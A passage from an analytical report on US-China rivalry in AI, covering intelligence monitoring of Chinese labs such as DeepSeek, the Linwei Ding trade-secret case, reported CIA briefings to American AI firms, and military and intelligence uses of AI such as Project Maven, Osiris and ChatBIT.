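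Such a list is useful for deciding which companies to sanction, but it doesn't show whether a model is being trained in a building, or which one. Chinese media reported in 2025 that many new data centres were largely idle. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a list of buildings in China leaves out. A count of chips doesn't show how well engineers use them, which is what surprised Washington about DeepSeek.

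### Papers, procurement notices and threat assessments

Chinese research papers show which problems a lab is working on and often how it solved them, sometimes months before a finished product appears. They are the best public early warning, provided someone competent reads them in time. But labs can leave out whatever they consider valuable, and China has been restricting foreign access to its databases.

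Government documents such as plans and funding calls show which fields Beijing intends to support. They are much less reliable as a guide to what will succeed, and they can draw attention towards state projects and away from private companies that Beijing does not direct.

To track the Chinese military's use of AI, analysts read the notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid, as CSET has done on a large scale. A notice is good evidence that a particular unit wanted a particular system, but it doesn't show that the system worked or reached the troops. The PLA also doesn't have to advertise its most secret purchases.

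Official threat assessments are supposed to combine all this with secret sources. In their annual assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the PLA probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. The public version gives its conclusions with hardly any of the evidence, so readers can't tell whether a judgement rests on an intercepted order or a newspaper article. The second judgement is also about plans, so readers learn little from it about what the PLA already uses.

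The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission separately advises Congress. In 2024 its first recommendation was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as humans. The commission told The Washington Times that it votes on recommendations in secret.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

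Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, later said that her team met senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, before the company released its first reasoning model in September 2024. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later.

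The estimate officials had received of when a rival would appear was right, but it seems they were poorly informed about where to look for one. Mulligan said that OpenAI had not expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese, and called it a "jarring moment" for the company, its competitors and the government.

DeepSeek's progress was visible in public. In May 2024 it released V2, a capable model so cheap that it started a price war among China's largest technology companies. In August its engineers published a paper describing a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek put an early version of R1 on its website, where anyone could try it, and claimed that it matched OpenAI's model on mathematics tests. A week later ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, under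 a headline calling the company a quiet giant that was leading China's AI race.

The last clue came on 26 December, when DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. DeepSeek wrote that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million. It also wrote that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people missed this in January.

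It was possible to follow DeepSeek without spying, and specialists who read Chinese AI papers did so. It is harder to establish why the news did not reach more officials. DeepSeek was a small private company, so an analyst watching state projects or famous firms such as Baidu could easily have overlooked it. Many people in Washington also expected export controls to keep Chinese labs further behind. The government had people who could have tested the early version of R1, but they were working on American models. In December 2024, for example, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

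Mulligan's account is limited because she was speaking for a company that wants closer ties with the government and could not describe everything the intelligence agencies knew. An analyst may have written an excellent memo on DeepSeek that is still classified. If so, it did not prevent the surprise she described among the officials it was meant for.

CAISI's faster testing would help with only part of this problem. CAISI can now tell officials how good a new Chinese model is within about a week of its release, but in 2024 they needed someone to tell them in November, or ideally in May, that this lab deserved attention.

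### Hannas's criticism and what followed

Sixteen months before R1, William Hannas warned a House subcommittee about this kind of failure. Hannas, who ran the CIA's open-source work on Chinese science and technology before he joined CSET, called American efforts to monitor foreign science "pathetic" in his testimony, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (Hannas, 2023). He thought they were worse than useless because they let officials believe that somebody was keeping watch.

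He blamed the agencies' preference for secrets and their neglect of foreign science, both of which CSET also criticises. The agencies spend their budgets on agents, intercepts and satellite images, and they rank foreign science below terrorism, economics, political leaders and military intentions. Open-source work on foreign science therefore comes, in his words, "last at the budgetary trough". A commission set up by Congress had already pointed out these biases in 2013.

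DeepSeek's rise supports much of this argument. The clues were in public scientific material, which Hannas accused the agencies of neglecting, and he had told Congress not to treat China's lag in language models as permanent. But he also thought Americans were overlooking China's brain-inspired AI, and counted about 30 laboratories and centres devoted to it. DeepSeek caught up with an ordinary language model, so a monitoring service built around his priorities might have spent 2024 watching other laboratories.

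Hannas's comparison with China also goes further than the evidence. He told Congress that the Chinese system was at least a hundred times better than the American one in size, quality, automation and several other respects. Counting staff would give a measure of size, but it is hard to see how anyone could put a number like that on quality.

Hannas wanted the analysis centre that CSET recommends to be outside the intelligence agencies or, failing that, directly under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them. Its staff would use unclassified data to follow foreign research, forecast where it was going, warn policymakers early and track technology transfers to China.

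Washington has since taken several smaller steps. In March 2024 the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA issued a strategy in which they called open-source intelligence the "INT of First Resort", whereas Hannas had complained that it came last. The AI Action Plan followed in 2025, with its orders to CAISI and the intelligence agencies. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, whose duties include assessing rivals' progress.

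None of these is the centre that Hannas wanted. The government publishes only the totals of its intelligence budgets, so it is difficult to tell whether the agencies have moved money or people into the work. Some of the changes have been cuts. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where Hannas would have put his centre if it could not be independent, announced plans to shrink by more than 40%.

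## Espionage and the passing of secrets to companies

Published papers and released models leave out much of what AI labs most want to protect, such as training methods and chip designs. The United States and China both spy on companies to learn such secrets. They have argued for years about whether a government may then pass a foreign company's secrets to domestic companies.

### Two uses of a stolen secret

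A 1995 CIA handbook, quoted in *Economic Intelligence in the Post-Cold War Era*, uses the term economic intelligence for information about other countries' economic resources, activities and policies. Commercial espionage means stealing a foreign company's secrets to help one's own companies compete. The same spying can serve either purpose. If the CIA recruited an engineer at a Chinese chipmaker, it could use what he knows to tell the president how many AI chips China can make, or it could pass his employer's designs to an American competitor. American criminal law uses "economic espionage" for something else, the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government.

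American officials have long treated economic intelligence as a normal part of government but considered commercial espionage theft. The privacy scholar Peter Swire defended this distinction after the Justice Department charged five PLA officers in 2014 with hacking American companies. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*, he argues that companies invest in new technology partly because the law protects their trade secrets, so stealing those secrets does economic damage that ordinary surveillance does not.

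The distinction also suited the United States, which had more commercial secrets to lose than any other country. David Cohen, a deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, acknowledges this in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He shows that the American refusal is much older than any written rule. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit carmakers that were losing ground to Japan, but the president's intelligence advisers rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Jimmy Carter, revived the idea and met strong resistance from his own officers. In the early 1990s a CIA officer told the agency's director that he would give his life for his country, but not for a company.

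The refusal to pass secrets to companies never covered weapons. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026) reports that during the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors. The contractors no doubt profited, but they were supplying the Pentagon, so the agency could regard the work as defence.

### What the American rule forbids

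Barack Obama put the rule in writing in January 2014, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a large number of the agency's documents. Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) let agencies collect foreign companies' private information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to "afford a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". A footnote added that looking for sanctions violations, or for a government's hidden influence over a company, did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

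Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 repeats the ban in nearly the same words. Biden revoked most of PPD-28 the same day, so the order is now the governing text.

Both documents govern only signals intelligence, which covers intercepted communications and much hacking, so they don't restrict what a CIA officer learns from a human source. They also restrict only why an agency collects a secret, so if the CIA steals a Chinese lab's plans to brief the president and later decides to share them with American labs, a government lawyer could argue that nobody broke the order. American officials had promised more in public. In 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that the agencies neither stole trade secrets for American companies nor gave those companies intelligence to make them more competitive.

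Criminal law does little to restrict commercial espionage by the US government, because the American trade-secret statute exempts otherwise lawful activity by a US government body (The Diplomat, 2015). The ban on such espionage is therefore mostly presidential policy, which a president can end by signing an order.

### The 2015 understanding

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The wording closely follows the American rule. Before then, China had responded to American complaints mainly by denying that it hacked companies and pointing to Snowden's disclosures, and the US was reportedly preparing sanctions.

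The understanding did not limit political or military spying, and it did not cover a spy service bribing an employee to carry files out. It was not a treaty, and it assigned nobody to check compliance.

It is unclear how much difference China's promise made. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese hacking groups it tracked had fallen steeply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. The 2014 charges and a reorganisation of the PLA may have contributed more to the fall, and some groups may have become harder to detect. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of technology companies in association with the MSS, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. China denied the accusation, and the two men have never stood trial.

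### Linwei Ding

The fullest public record of AI secrets taken for Chinese companies concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to prosecutors, he copied confidential files for about a year, starting in May 2022.

Prosecutors said he pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid detection. He took thousands of pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to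 Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding started copying around the time a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said the company offered to make him its chief technology officer and that he spent months in China helping it raise money. He then founded his own start-up in Shanghai while Google was still paying him. He circulated a document telling potential backers that his team knew Google's computing platform and only needed to replicate and upgrade it. Meanwhile, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in America, making it look as though he was at work there.

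Google discovered in December 2023 that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* of February 2025 charged him under two statutes with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

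Ding argued that the espionage charges could not stand because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, writing that the statute does not require such sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. But he told the lawyers in April 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

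In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The Justice Department said in its announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, that he had stolen the secrets to benefit the People's Republic of China. The evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

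On 20 August Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and let the seven for theft stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The judge acquitted Ding of espionage even though the law did not require prosecutors to show that Beijing had ordered or even known of the theft. They only had to prove what Ding himself intended or knew, and the judge found that they had not. Chinese officials may still have taken an interest in him. But the case shows that Ding stole from his employer to get rich in China, and anyone who cites it as proof of Chinese state espionage is relying on the half of the verdict that the judge overturned.

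The US government still stands by its account. In October the State Department sanctioned the business network of Ding, the former Google engineer (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions list includes five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to*). Officials can impose sanctions with much less evidence than a conviction requires. Ding is appealing the theft convictions.

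No public evidence shows that anyone used Google's files to build a working supercomputer or train a leading model. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had, because taking a secret is a crime whether or not the secret proves useful.

### Other convictions, charges and claims

Two Apple cases involve self-driving cars, which depend heavily on AI. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's car project, copied confidential files before leaving to join the Chinese carmaker XPeng. The FBI arrested him in 2018 as he was about to fly to China, and he pleaded guilty in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged another former Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, with stealing the project's source code. He had already left for China, so he has not been tried. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement in either case.

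The clearest conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer for this kind of spying involved jet engines, not AI. Xu Yanjun of the MSS tried to obtain jet-engine technology from a GE Aviation employee who was by then cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. His case is strong evidence that the MSS steals from companies to benefit Chinese industry. The MSS probably targets AI too, but that is an inference the case does not prove.

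American officials speak as if they have more evidence than is public. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that witnesses told a House committee in June that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts. Such witnesses may know of classified cases, but the public has only their word. Cohen cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. This is good evidence that the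 espionage is long-running, but the count covers every industry and ends before the recent competition over frontier models was fully under way. Some American complaints about stolen AI concern distillation, which is more a dispute about access and terms of use than classic spying.

Court records probably make Chinese AI espionage look clumsier than it is. The FBI catches people like Ding, who uploaded his employer's secrets to an account on his employer's cloud service. A competent MSS operation inside an American lab might never lead to charges, and even if it did, the case might never go to trial, because a trial can expose how the government discovered the operation.

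### American spying on Huawei

In March 2014 the New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel published NSA documents from Snowden's collection about an operation called Shotgiant. The agency had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, which then mainly made telephone and network equipment. The NSA read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and obtained source code for some of the company's products.

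The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had secret ties to the PLA. It also wanted to learn how Huawei's equipment worked so that it could spy on people in other countries who used it. When documents describing these aims came out, the White House said that the United States did not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive or profitable.

The NSA's own documents are very strong evidence of a break-in, but they provide no evidence that Cisco or any other competitor received Huawei's code, and nothing published since has shown that one did. That distinction may matter little to Huawei, because source code is among a technology company's most valuable secrets and Huawei could not know what the NSA would do with it. The operation also predates Huawei's rise as China's leading designer of AI chips, so it shows what the NSA was able and willing to do to a Chinese company,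 but not whether the agency has taken AI secrets from one.

China has made broader accusations since. In 2023 the MSS said that the NSA had been inside Huawei's servers since 2009, which adds little to the Snowden documents. In December 2024 China's national cyber-emergency centre said that American hackers had stolen trade secrets from two technology companies, which it did not name. The centre published some technical details but did not show that an American company received any of the secrets, and no independent investigator has confirmed who the hackers were.

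American officials have become more open about their interest in Chinese companies. In May 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told Axios that helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries was a priority (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). On 8 September 2026 he told a conference in Washington that the CIA needed different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. The New York Times called his remarks "rare", according to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026).

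China's Commerce Ministry responded three days later, accusing Ellis of declaring Chinese companies legitimate targets for espionage. Citing PPD-28 and Executive Order 14086, it said the United States was ignoring limits it had set for itself. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) quotes the ministry's description of Chinese breakthroughs as "the fruits of the dedicated efforts of Chinese researchers and enterprises". The ministry also threatened punishment under China's Counter-Espionage Law.

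The ministry misread the rule. The order lets American agencies spy on foreign companies for national security. The Axios interview would have been better evidence for the ministry's case, because helping American companies stay ahead is very close to the purpose the order forbids, unless one accepts that their lead is itself a matter of national security.

| Case | Best public evidence | Role of a government | Did a rival company get the secrets? |
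|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Theft convictions, under appeal | Not proved | He took them for his own start-up |
| Zhang, Apple | Guilty plea | None alleged | Not shown |
| Wang, Apple | Indictment, no trial | None alleged | Not shown |
| Xu, GE Aviation | Jury conviction | MSS officer | No, the attempt failed |
| NSA, Huawei | The NSA's own leaked documents | NSA operation | Not shown |
| Two unnamed Chinese companies | Accusation by a Chinese agency | Alleged | Not shown |

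By the same standard, neither government has publicly proved that the other stole AI secrets and gave them to a company. Outside AI, the evidence against China is stronger, mainly because of Xu's conviction. The NSA's break-in at Huawei is at least as well documented as anything on the Chinese side, but American policy allows its known purposes.

### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work with leading American AI companies, to help them keep their lead. Its sources were one current and two former US officials. One of the former officials said that the CIA had created a new unit to do this. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as writing that the briefings "appear to break" with the policy against giving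 American companies foreign trade secrets.

Stan (2026) reports in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its intelligence services are trying to get. A current and a former official named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, which different accounts of the report call xAI or SpaceXSI, as the recipients. The Post could not establish which of the five actually receive briefings, or how much detail the CIA gives them. The newspaper disclosed in its report that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

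The companies, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment or did not reply. The CIA also would not explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order. The current official said that Congress had been notified. That makes a rogue operation unlikely, but it doesn't show what the companies have been told.

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded the next day that China was "gravely concerned". She accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, and said China would protect its companies' rights and its own right to development.

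The reporting clearly supports the claim that American agencies brief companies on cyber threats to their intellectual property, often hiding where the information came from. This practice is neither new nor very controversial. Telling Anthropic or Google that the MSS is after a particular technology is the same kind of warning, even if the CIA learned of it by spying.

Reports on where Chinese labs are advancing or struggling go further, because they could help American labs decide what to work on. A lab that hears that a Chinese competitor spent six months on a training method and abandoned it may save itself the same six months, without seeing any code. But the briefings might equally offer only a broad judgement, such as that China is short of good chips, which any newspaper reader could have guessed. The Post's sources did not make clear how specific the briefings are, so their commercial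 value could be large or close to nothing.

No published account reports that the CIA has given an American lab a Chinese company's code, model weights or chip designs. TechSpot's statement that the agency "has crossed a line it kept for decades" is fair if the line was against giving companies any secret analysis meant to keep them ahead. The reporting does not support the statement if the line was only against giving them a rival's trade secrets.

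### Cohen's case for lifting the ban

Two months before the Post's report, Cohen argued in his essay that the United States should openly have its intelligence agencies collect foreign companies' commercial secrets and give them to the American firms working on frontier technologies. Nobody has yet shown that the CIA is doing this.

He accepts that the ban once made sense. Washington did not want to distort markets by favouring particular companies, and most technology that mattered for security came from government programmes. The United States was also so far ahead that it had more to lose than to gain from making commercial spying acceptable. He argues that private companies now make the breakthroughs that security depends on, and that China is contesting or erasing the American lead in many fields. In his view, a country that alone refuses to spy for its companies puts itself at a disadvantage.

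According to 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Cohen's proposal, the spying would target only adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies would share the results only in designated frontier fields. Cohen also calls for rules and oversight to preserve competition and to stop anyone from using the intelligence for partisan or personal ends. He thinks the president should formally lift the ban, so quiet briefings that leave Biden's order in place would presumably not satisfy him.

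Rascoe (2026) asked Cohen on NPR on 6 December whether a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia had made the proposal more urgent (*Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage*).

Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told the South China Morning Post that Cohen was wrong on many counts. His main worry is corruption, because a government that can give valuable secrets to companies must choose which ones get them. The Post's report shows how this might work in AI. If five large companies receive secret briefings, a start-up competing with them is at a disadvantage, and each of the five has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. Cohen's oversight rules are meant to prevent this, but the public could hardly check whether they worked, since the intelligence and the list of recipients would be secret.

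Chase also worries that the spying would weaken the protection of intellectual property, which depends on companies trusting a government with their secrets. He asks who would apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology and giving it away. Patents are a poor example because patent offices publish them. His argument is stronger for the confidential files that companies must show to regulators. Foreign companies would have the most reason to worry, though limiting the spying to four adversaries would reassure a German company more than a Chinese one.

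Cohen's own reasoning supports another objection. He says the old ban suited a country that was ahead, and the United States is still ahead in frontier AI models. It therefore has more to lose if both countries accept commercial theft, and less to gain, because Chinese labs already publish many of their methods and weights. His argument is stronger for batteries, where Chinese companies lead, than for language models. It may also hold for some narrower AI problems, such as training large models on fewer or weaker chips, if Chinese labs have found methods they keep secret.

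Sharing would also put sources at risk. An agent in a Chinese lab might be one of very few people who know a fact, and the MSS could trace the leak if an American company suddenly acted on that fact. Secrets could also leak from the American companies, because AI researchers change employers often and, as Ding's case shows, an engineer can copy material for a year without a large technology company noticing.

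China is already doing more to protect its technology. In October its Commerce Ministry published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreign entities, and its science ministry proposed export limits on 14 technologies in fields including AI. The drafts are part of a longer Chinese effort to keep technology at home, so Ellis's speech can't fully explain them, though it may have strengthened the case for them.

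### Is the United States adopting a practice it condemned?

American officials condemned China for using its intelligence services to help Chinese companies, and the CIA is now reported to be using secret intelligence to help American ones. There is decent evidence that China's practice led to the CIA's. Anadolu Agency's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) reports that officials linked the briefings to growing concern that China obtains American secrets and passes them to its own firms. Cohen gives China's behaviour as a main reason to lift the ban. These stated reasons are stronger evidence that the US is responding to China than similar timing alone would be.

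The US response counters China's espionage more than it copies it. The United States did not learn the idea from China. Early American governments paid bounties for technology stolen from Britain, and France and Israel have also spied on American companies. Washington accuses China of stealing designs so that Chinese companies can build the same products. The briefings, as reported, do not do this, but they do imitate one part of it, because a US spy service is now working to give American companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

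American officials can reply that frontier AI is as much a matter of national security as fighter aircraft were in the Cold War, so helping AI labs is no different from giving Soviet plans to defence contractors. The argument has some force, because the Pentagon buys these companies' models. But the same companies also sell chatbots to the public and compete with Chinese firms for customers around the world. If a lead in a commercial technology counts as national security, China can use the same argument to justify helping its own companies, and the distinction that Obama persuaded Xi to accept in 2015 means very little.

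If the briefings include a Chinese lab's unpublished methods, the United States is doing what it accused China of, but if they contain only warnings and broad assessments, it has only loosened its old policy. The congressional intelligence committees could ask the CIA whether any briefing has included material taken from inside a Chinese company, and they could publish the yes-or-no answer without revealing a source.

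## AI tools inside the intelligence services

American and Chinese intelligence services are both turning to AI to get through their backlogs of intercepts, images and web pages. American officials give speeches about tools that their analysts already use, but Chinese services say very little, so outsiders rely on papers, patents and tenders, which show what somebody designed or wanted to buy. This difference in public evidence may make American tools look further ahead than they are.

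### What the Chinese documents can show

*Artificial Eyes* (2025), Zoe Haver's study for Recorded Future, is the fullest public account of the PLA's tools. Haver reviewed PLA newspapers, papers by PLA researchers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onwards. Chinese writers often refer to a "large model" without saying what kind, so she counted one as generative AI only if other evidence confirmed it.

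Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in military procurement records, but only three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking it for intelligence work. Another 15 were plausible but too vague to confirm. Secret purchases may not appear in these records, so the true number could be much higher. Haver did not test whether any of the tools worked, and she warns that their developers and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

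Much less is public about the MSS. In December 2023 the New York Times reported, citing internal memos, that MSS officers wanted an AI program that would compile instant dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district. It would draw on cameras, number plates and phone data, and help officers choose targets and find the targets' weaknesses. The memos are good evidence of what the MSS wanted, but not of how well the program worked.

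### Collecting and sorting

The CIA could not copy the MSS's embassy system in Beijing, because that system depends on controlling the city's cameras. Hacking is easier to compare. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers used Claude for most of the work, but only a few attempts succeeded. Anthropic did not say which Chinese agency was responsible, and China denies sponsoring hackers.

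The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* adds that the agency was using it for attack as well as defense. If both accounts are right, hackers working for the US and Chinese governments have used models from the same American company. Their use of a common source doesn't show that either government learned the idea from the other.

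American agencies have used AI to sort images for much longer. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video and satellite photographs than its staff could look at, and Maven was in operational use early the next year, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, took over Maven's work on images in January 2023. Maven's software marks objects in images and video, directs analysts to unusual activity, and supports targeting. Bredenkamp (2026), the NGA's director, told Congress that the agency would take in more than three times as much data by fiscal year 2032.

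The NSA's public statements about using AI to sort intelligence are more tentative. In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said the agency was "looking at how to use" AI to sort through far more material, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected AI to speed up comparisons that take analysts days or weeks.

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied in October 2024 for a patent on using language models to process satellite imagery. A user types a request, and the model works out which satellite data it needs, prepares the data and analyses the target area. Maven's vision software, by contrast, finds objects and leaves the planning to people. In December 2023, the NGA had asked companies for a model closer to the Chinese design, one that would extract information from imagery in response to spoken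 or typed questions. The Chinese inventors could have read that request, but they could also have reached the idea independently, since a year after ChatGPT's release many engineers were trying to let people question their data in ordinary language.

### Translating, analysing and reporting

Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool for open-source material. Osiris writes summaries with notes on their sources and lets analysts ask follow-up questions. It uses models from several companies, partly because the leading model keeps changing. The CIA also had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including work on translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

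Several Chinese designs would do parts of the same job. In December 2024, a research centre of the PLA's Academy of Military Science (AMS) applied to patent a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Another AMS institute proposed pairing a large model with smaller ones to produce intelligence summaries cheaply. In April 2025, an unnamed PLA or defence-industry buyer sought a service to gather and translate news and social media, answer questions about them and write reports.

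The most ambitious design comes from a research academy of NORINCO, a state-owned weapons maker. Its engineers applied for a patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. They start with ChatGLM, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They build nine datasets, covering subjects such as intelligence reports and tactics, from five kinds of intelligence (open sources, human agents, intercepted signals, geographic data and technical data on weapons). Military specialists check the examples used to train the model. A separate store of recent intelligence, updated in real time, supplies facts when somebody asks a question. Prompt templates specify the model's role, its task, the background, the data to use and the form of the answer.

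Haver reports the inventors' claim, made in a patent, that the model can support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. A patent office does not check the quality of a model's assessments of an enemy.

American agencies have publicly gone further in using AI to produce finished reports. In June 2025 the NGA's director said the agency was putting a "machine-generated" label on products that no human had touched. The label shows which steps a machine performed, such as examining the image or sending out the result. In April 2026 Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that it may have been the first report of its kind, though the NGA was already circulating machine-made products ten months earlier.

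Ellis did not disclose the report's subject or whether anyone found it useful. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also described plans for AI "coworkers" that would draft judgements and check them against the agency's standards, and for officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA wants several suppliers so that no single company can restrict how it uses AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA has since opened an office to deal with companies and that the NSA plans a centre devoted to AI.

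### Warning

Intelligence services on both sides want AI to give them early warning of crises. The NGA began a five-year programme called ASPEN in May 2023, partly to learn what normal activity at a site looks like so that analysts can spot preparations for an attack (NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*). In November 2024, a likely PLA buyer sought a generative AI system that would find early signs of infectious disease in online data. The Chinese contractor TRS advertises a model that it says can predict how international crises will escalate.

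The American contractor Rhombus Power similarly says its AI put the chance of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine at 80% four months beforehand. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the system is accurate. If its 80% forecasts are reliable, about 80 of every 100 should come true, but nobody outside the company can check how often they were wrong.

### ChatBIT, a military model built on Llama

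In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from two AMS institutes, described ChatBIT, a model for military open-source intelligence. They built it on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Haver identifies the base model as Llama 13B, while *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn, identifies it as Llama 2 13B, from the next generation. Both versions were about a year old at the time.

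China Brief's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* cites the ChatBIT paper in explaining low-rank adaptation, a way to specialise a model with relatively little computing power. The developer leaves a layer's original grid of weights, W, unchanged and trains two smaller grids, a tall, thin one called B and a short, wide one called A. The layer then uses W + BA. A typical grid in Llama 13B is 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, a common choice, the developer trains only about 82,000 numbers for that grid, or 0.3% as many.

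ChatBIT's developers used 100,000 military dialogue records to adapt Llama. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. Her comparison is misleading because Llama had already had that training, and specialising a model takes far less data. American university researchers had used about 70,000 conversations to turn Llama into Vicuna-13B, the model that ChatBIT was tested against.

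ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to use military phrases, so it could score well without being more accurate. In one of the developers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong, but the developers chose the examples themselves. They did not report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

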